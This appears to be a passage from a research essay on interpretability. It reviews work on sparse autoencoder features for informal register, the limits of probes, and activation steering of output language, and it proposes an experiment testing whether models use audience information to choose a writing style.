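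Kialy and colleagues then tested whether the shared features could change what the model writes. They averaged the directions of the ten features from layer 20 and added the result to the activations while the model completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was". They did this in nine languages, including six that had not been used to choose the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. In every language, completions became less formal as the push towards informality grew stronger, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. In the six new languages, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal push to 0.25 with the strongest informal one. Directions built from random features, tested only in English and German, had almost no effect.

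The evidence for transfer is stronger in some languages than in others. GPT-4o-mini scored the completions for formality, and its scores correlated well with human ratings in English (0.77) and German (0.80), but less well in Hebrew (0.47) and Russian (0.37). Nobody checked its scores against human ratings in the other five languages. About 10% of the completions switched language, mostly to English.

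### Is this an abstract notion of informality?

The slang and literal uses share the same word, but the neighbouring words can still distinguish them. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the word "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" can contain information about "movie" and "straight".

Many of the slang senses also express praise. A feature for enthusiastic praise would therefore be active more often on slang sentences in all three languages, and a push towards enthusiasm could easily make a completion less formal. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it removes every difference between the slang and literal sentences, including differences in topic and emotion. A better test would include formal praise ("The performance was magnificent") and informal complaints ("That film was trash").

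Kialy and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing the features as strongly associated with informal register but not "fully content-abstract". They also found that about half of the shared features raise the probability of informal words such as "dudes" and "vibes". These words were mostly English even for some features that distinguished slang only in other languages, so the shared set may centre on English. Still, a detector for a list of English words couldn't respond to Hebrew slang. When pushed toward informality, the model also used native Russian slang that wasn't a direct translation from English. Its representation of informality therefore extends beyond particular words, even if it is mixed with other things.

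Recognising informality is also different from having information about when it is appropriate. A person could recognise slang and still use it in a letter of condolence. In the experiment, the model was given sentences to complete with no information about who would read them, and pushing it towards informality worked whether or not informality was suitable. Of the three things a probe might find, a norm would connect the setting to the output. These features instead respond to the register of the text the model reads and change the register of the text it writes. If the same features do both, they may help the wording of a prompt influence the story directly.

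### Features that respond to a few words

Features that seem to represent something abstract sometimes respond to a few common words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are more active on text containing step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria, which would also suit a feature for writing for children:

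| Criterion | For reasoning | For writing for small children |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Active on reasoning, and much less on other text | Active when the audience is a small child, and much less otherwise |
| No response to cues alone | Inactive when other text merely contains words such as "therefore" | Inactive when a request for a journal article mentions a bedtime story |
| Stability under rewording | Still active when the same reasoning appears in other words | Still active when a prompt only implies the child's age |

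For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then took a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

Next, they took 248 of the features that had passed and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and it reworded reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 met all three criteria. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down". Because no feature met all the criteria, the results can't show whether the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning feature if one existed.

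Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why sparse autoencoders might favour simple cues. In their idealised model, an activation has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ corresponds to a cue that is the same in every example. The vector $g$ varies randomly across $k-1$ other directions and represents everything that differs between examples. For style, $v_1$ could be the phrase "bedtime story", and $g$ could be the many other ways a prompt can indicate a young listener.

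Sparse autoencoders try to reproduce activations with few active features. In this model, the penalty for using features shrinks the amount along every direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller amounts to zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, so that the two parts are equally strong on average, and let $\lambda/2 = 0.3$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, the typical amount along each one is only 0.1, so almost all of it disappears. The theorem gives an upper limit on the average energy (the sum of squares) that survives from this part:

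$$\text{surviving energy} \le b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Here $u = 3$, and less than 0.3% of the energy survives. If the same part were spread over only four directions, about 35% would survive.

The calculation leaves out how an autoencoder learns its features, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. But it gives one reason a search could find a feature for "bedtime" and none for writing for children, even in a model that uses information about young listeners. That information could be spread over many features or mixed with cues. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found single features that controlled some literary techniques, but none for free indirect discourse, in which the narration takes on a character's thoughts without phrases such as "she thought".

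Failing to find a norm feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has no norm representation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that such a representation exists, and expects a search for single features to fail 80% of the time if it does and 95% of the time if it doesn't. A failed search lowers that chance only to about 27%.

### Why decoding does not establish causal use

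A model can contain information that has no effect on its output, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether it is used. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this for the choice of output language in two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each layer, Srivastav found the direction that best separated sentences in two languages, then pushed the activations along it:

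$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

The vector $d$ is the direction, $\Delta$ is the average distance between the languages along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. At layer 18 of Qwen, the push turned replies to English prompts into text that was 99% Chinese characters. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced 3% Chinese characters, so the effect came from the direction of the push and not just its size.

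Removing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on it. Qwen's replies to Chinese prompts were normally 89% Chinese. Removing the language direction from an early or middle layer made no difference, but removing it from the last layer reduced the share to 18%, and the replies were mostly in English. So a direction can separate two languages at a layer without being necessary there. Spanish replies often stayed in Spanish after the removal, which suggests that the models encode language in more than one way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly found that removing one probe direction doesn't erase the information the probe detected. Researchers should train a new probe after the removal to see what information remains.

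Steering can also change more than intended. In one of Srivastav's examples, the normal Chinese reply correctly stated that Bob Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but the reply steered into English denied it. Anyone steering the rabbit story would therefore need to check that the rabbit still finds its mother.

The features that a probe relies on most may not be the ones that affect behaviour most. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a direction associated with the truth of statements changed a model's answers for 18% of the statements. Removing the 16 features closest to that direction changed the answers for 7%, and removing 16 features that were both close to the direction and influential on the output changed them for 12%.

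Whether a push works also depends on where it happens. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\text{effect} \approx \sigma(Jv)\;\sigma(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}(r, Jv)$$

Here $v$ is the push, $Jv$ is the resulting change in the model's scores for possible next tokens, and $r$ marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

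- Capacity, $\sigma(Jv)$, is how strongly the push affects the output at all.
- Responsiveness, $\sigma(r)$, is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the marked tokens have a total probability $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.
- Alignment, $\mathrm{Corr}(r, Jv)$, is how well the push favours the marked tokens over others.

After "The juvenile then", scholarly words might have a combined probability of 0.5, which gives a responsiveness of 0.5. After "The bunny gave her mummy a great big", their combined probability might be 0.001, which gives a responsiveness of about 0.03. If the other factors were equal, the same push toward scholarly words would have about a sixteenth of the effect in the second context.

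In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a similar reversal: after a long conversation about chakras, steering towards treating statements as factual had the opposite effect. One failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use some information.

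Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. These were 17% to 118% better for steering than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and only slightly less accurate at detecting concepts (90% compared with 94%). Much of what made the ordinary probes accurate evidently had little influence on the output.

### An experiment for style

The following proposed design combines these methods to test whether a model uses information about the audience to choose a register. Its numbers are invented.

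1. **Train a probe for the setting.** Researchers collect prompts for small children and for specialists, with several genres for each audience so that the probe can't rely on genre. They train it first on prompts whose setting and wording agree, then test it on conflicts. If it labels the scholarly rabbit request as a text for specialists, it has learned the wording. They then train a new probe on all four combinations in equal numbers.

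2. **Test it on implied settings.** The probe should recognise a small child from the brother who can nearly tie his shoes, and it should distinguish the paired prompts that put the biologist and the five-year-old in opposite roles. A classifier that sees only the words serves as a baseline.

3. **Separate the setting from the planned register.** A different probe predicts the register that the model goes on to write. For a bedtime story written like a contract, the setting probe should still indicate a small child, while the register probe should indicate legal prose.

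4. **Swap the setting and keep the wording.** Two prompts ask for a museum label and describe the same rabbit in the same neutral words, but one label is for five-year-olds and the other is for biologists. While the model processes the children's prompt, researchers replace only the part of its activations that the setting probe reads:

$$h' = h_{\text{child}} + P\,(h_{\text{biologist}} - h_{\text{child}})$$

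The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that the probe uses. The swap should be at the words that describe the audience, in several layers. In the earliest layers, the model may not yet have combined those words into a setting. In late layers, activations at the rest of the prompt may already encode the original audience. A swap at the end of the prompt is harder to interpret, because it could transfer a finished plan to write scholarly prose.

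5. **Measure the register of the output.** Judges who haven't seen the prompt rate each label, and someone checks that the events are the same. If $R$ is the average register score, the effect of the swap is

$$\text{swap effect} = \frac{R_{\text{swap}} - R_{\text{child}}}{R_{\text{biologist}} - R_{\text{child}}}$$

If the children's labels have an average grade of 4, the biologists' labels 12, and the labels after the swap 10, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75.

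6. **Compare with other directions.** Random directions show what any disturbance of the same size would do. Word-identity directions show what a few words would do. Researchers can find these by comparing prompts for the same audience that do and don't mention five-year-olds in passing. An effect of 0.75 would be impressive if the random directions gave 0.02 and the word-identity directions gave 0.10, but not if the word-identity directions gave 0.70.

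7. **Repeat the swap in unseen settings.** The directions stay the same, but the genre is new. Researchers could insert the information about small children into a prompt for a contract between two adults who share a bicycle. The contract should become easier to read but remain a contract. If it begins with "Once upon a time", the directions carry a genre as well as an audience.

The directions should be found on one set of prompts and tested on another. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical answers, removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51% to 26% on the data used to find them. On new data, removing them made almost no difference.

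| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on agreeing prompts labels conflicts by their wording | The probe learned the wording, which says little about whether the model has a norm |
| The probe recognises implied audiences, but swaps don't change the register | The model has information about the audience but may not use these directions to choose a style |
| Word-identity directions work as well as setting directions | A lexical cue detector |
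| Swaps work only in familiar genres | Memorised pairings or separate rules |
| Swaps work with varied wording and in unseen settings, and the control directions do little | An abstract norm representation |

Researchers could also remove the setting directions and check whether texts in many genres become less suited to their audiences, as they should if all the genres rely on one mechanism. The change may be visible for only one audience, though, because a model without information about the setting would probably use its default style, much as Qwen defaulted to English. If that style is simple prose, the texts for specialists would become simpler, while those for children would stay simple.

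The swaps should include settings where common practice departs from the norm, such as the hospital leaflets written in dense medical prose. If the model's choice of register follows the norm there, adding the information that patients will read the leaflet should make its prose plainer.
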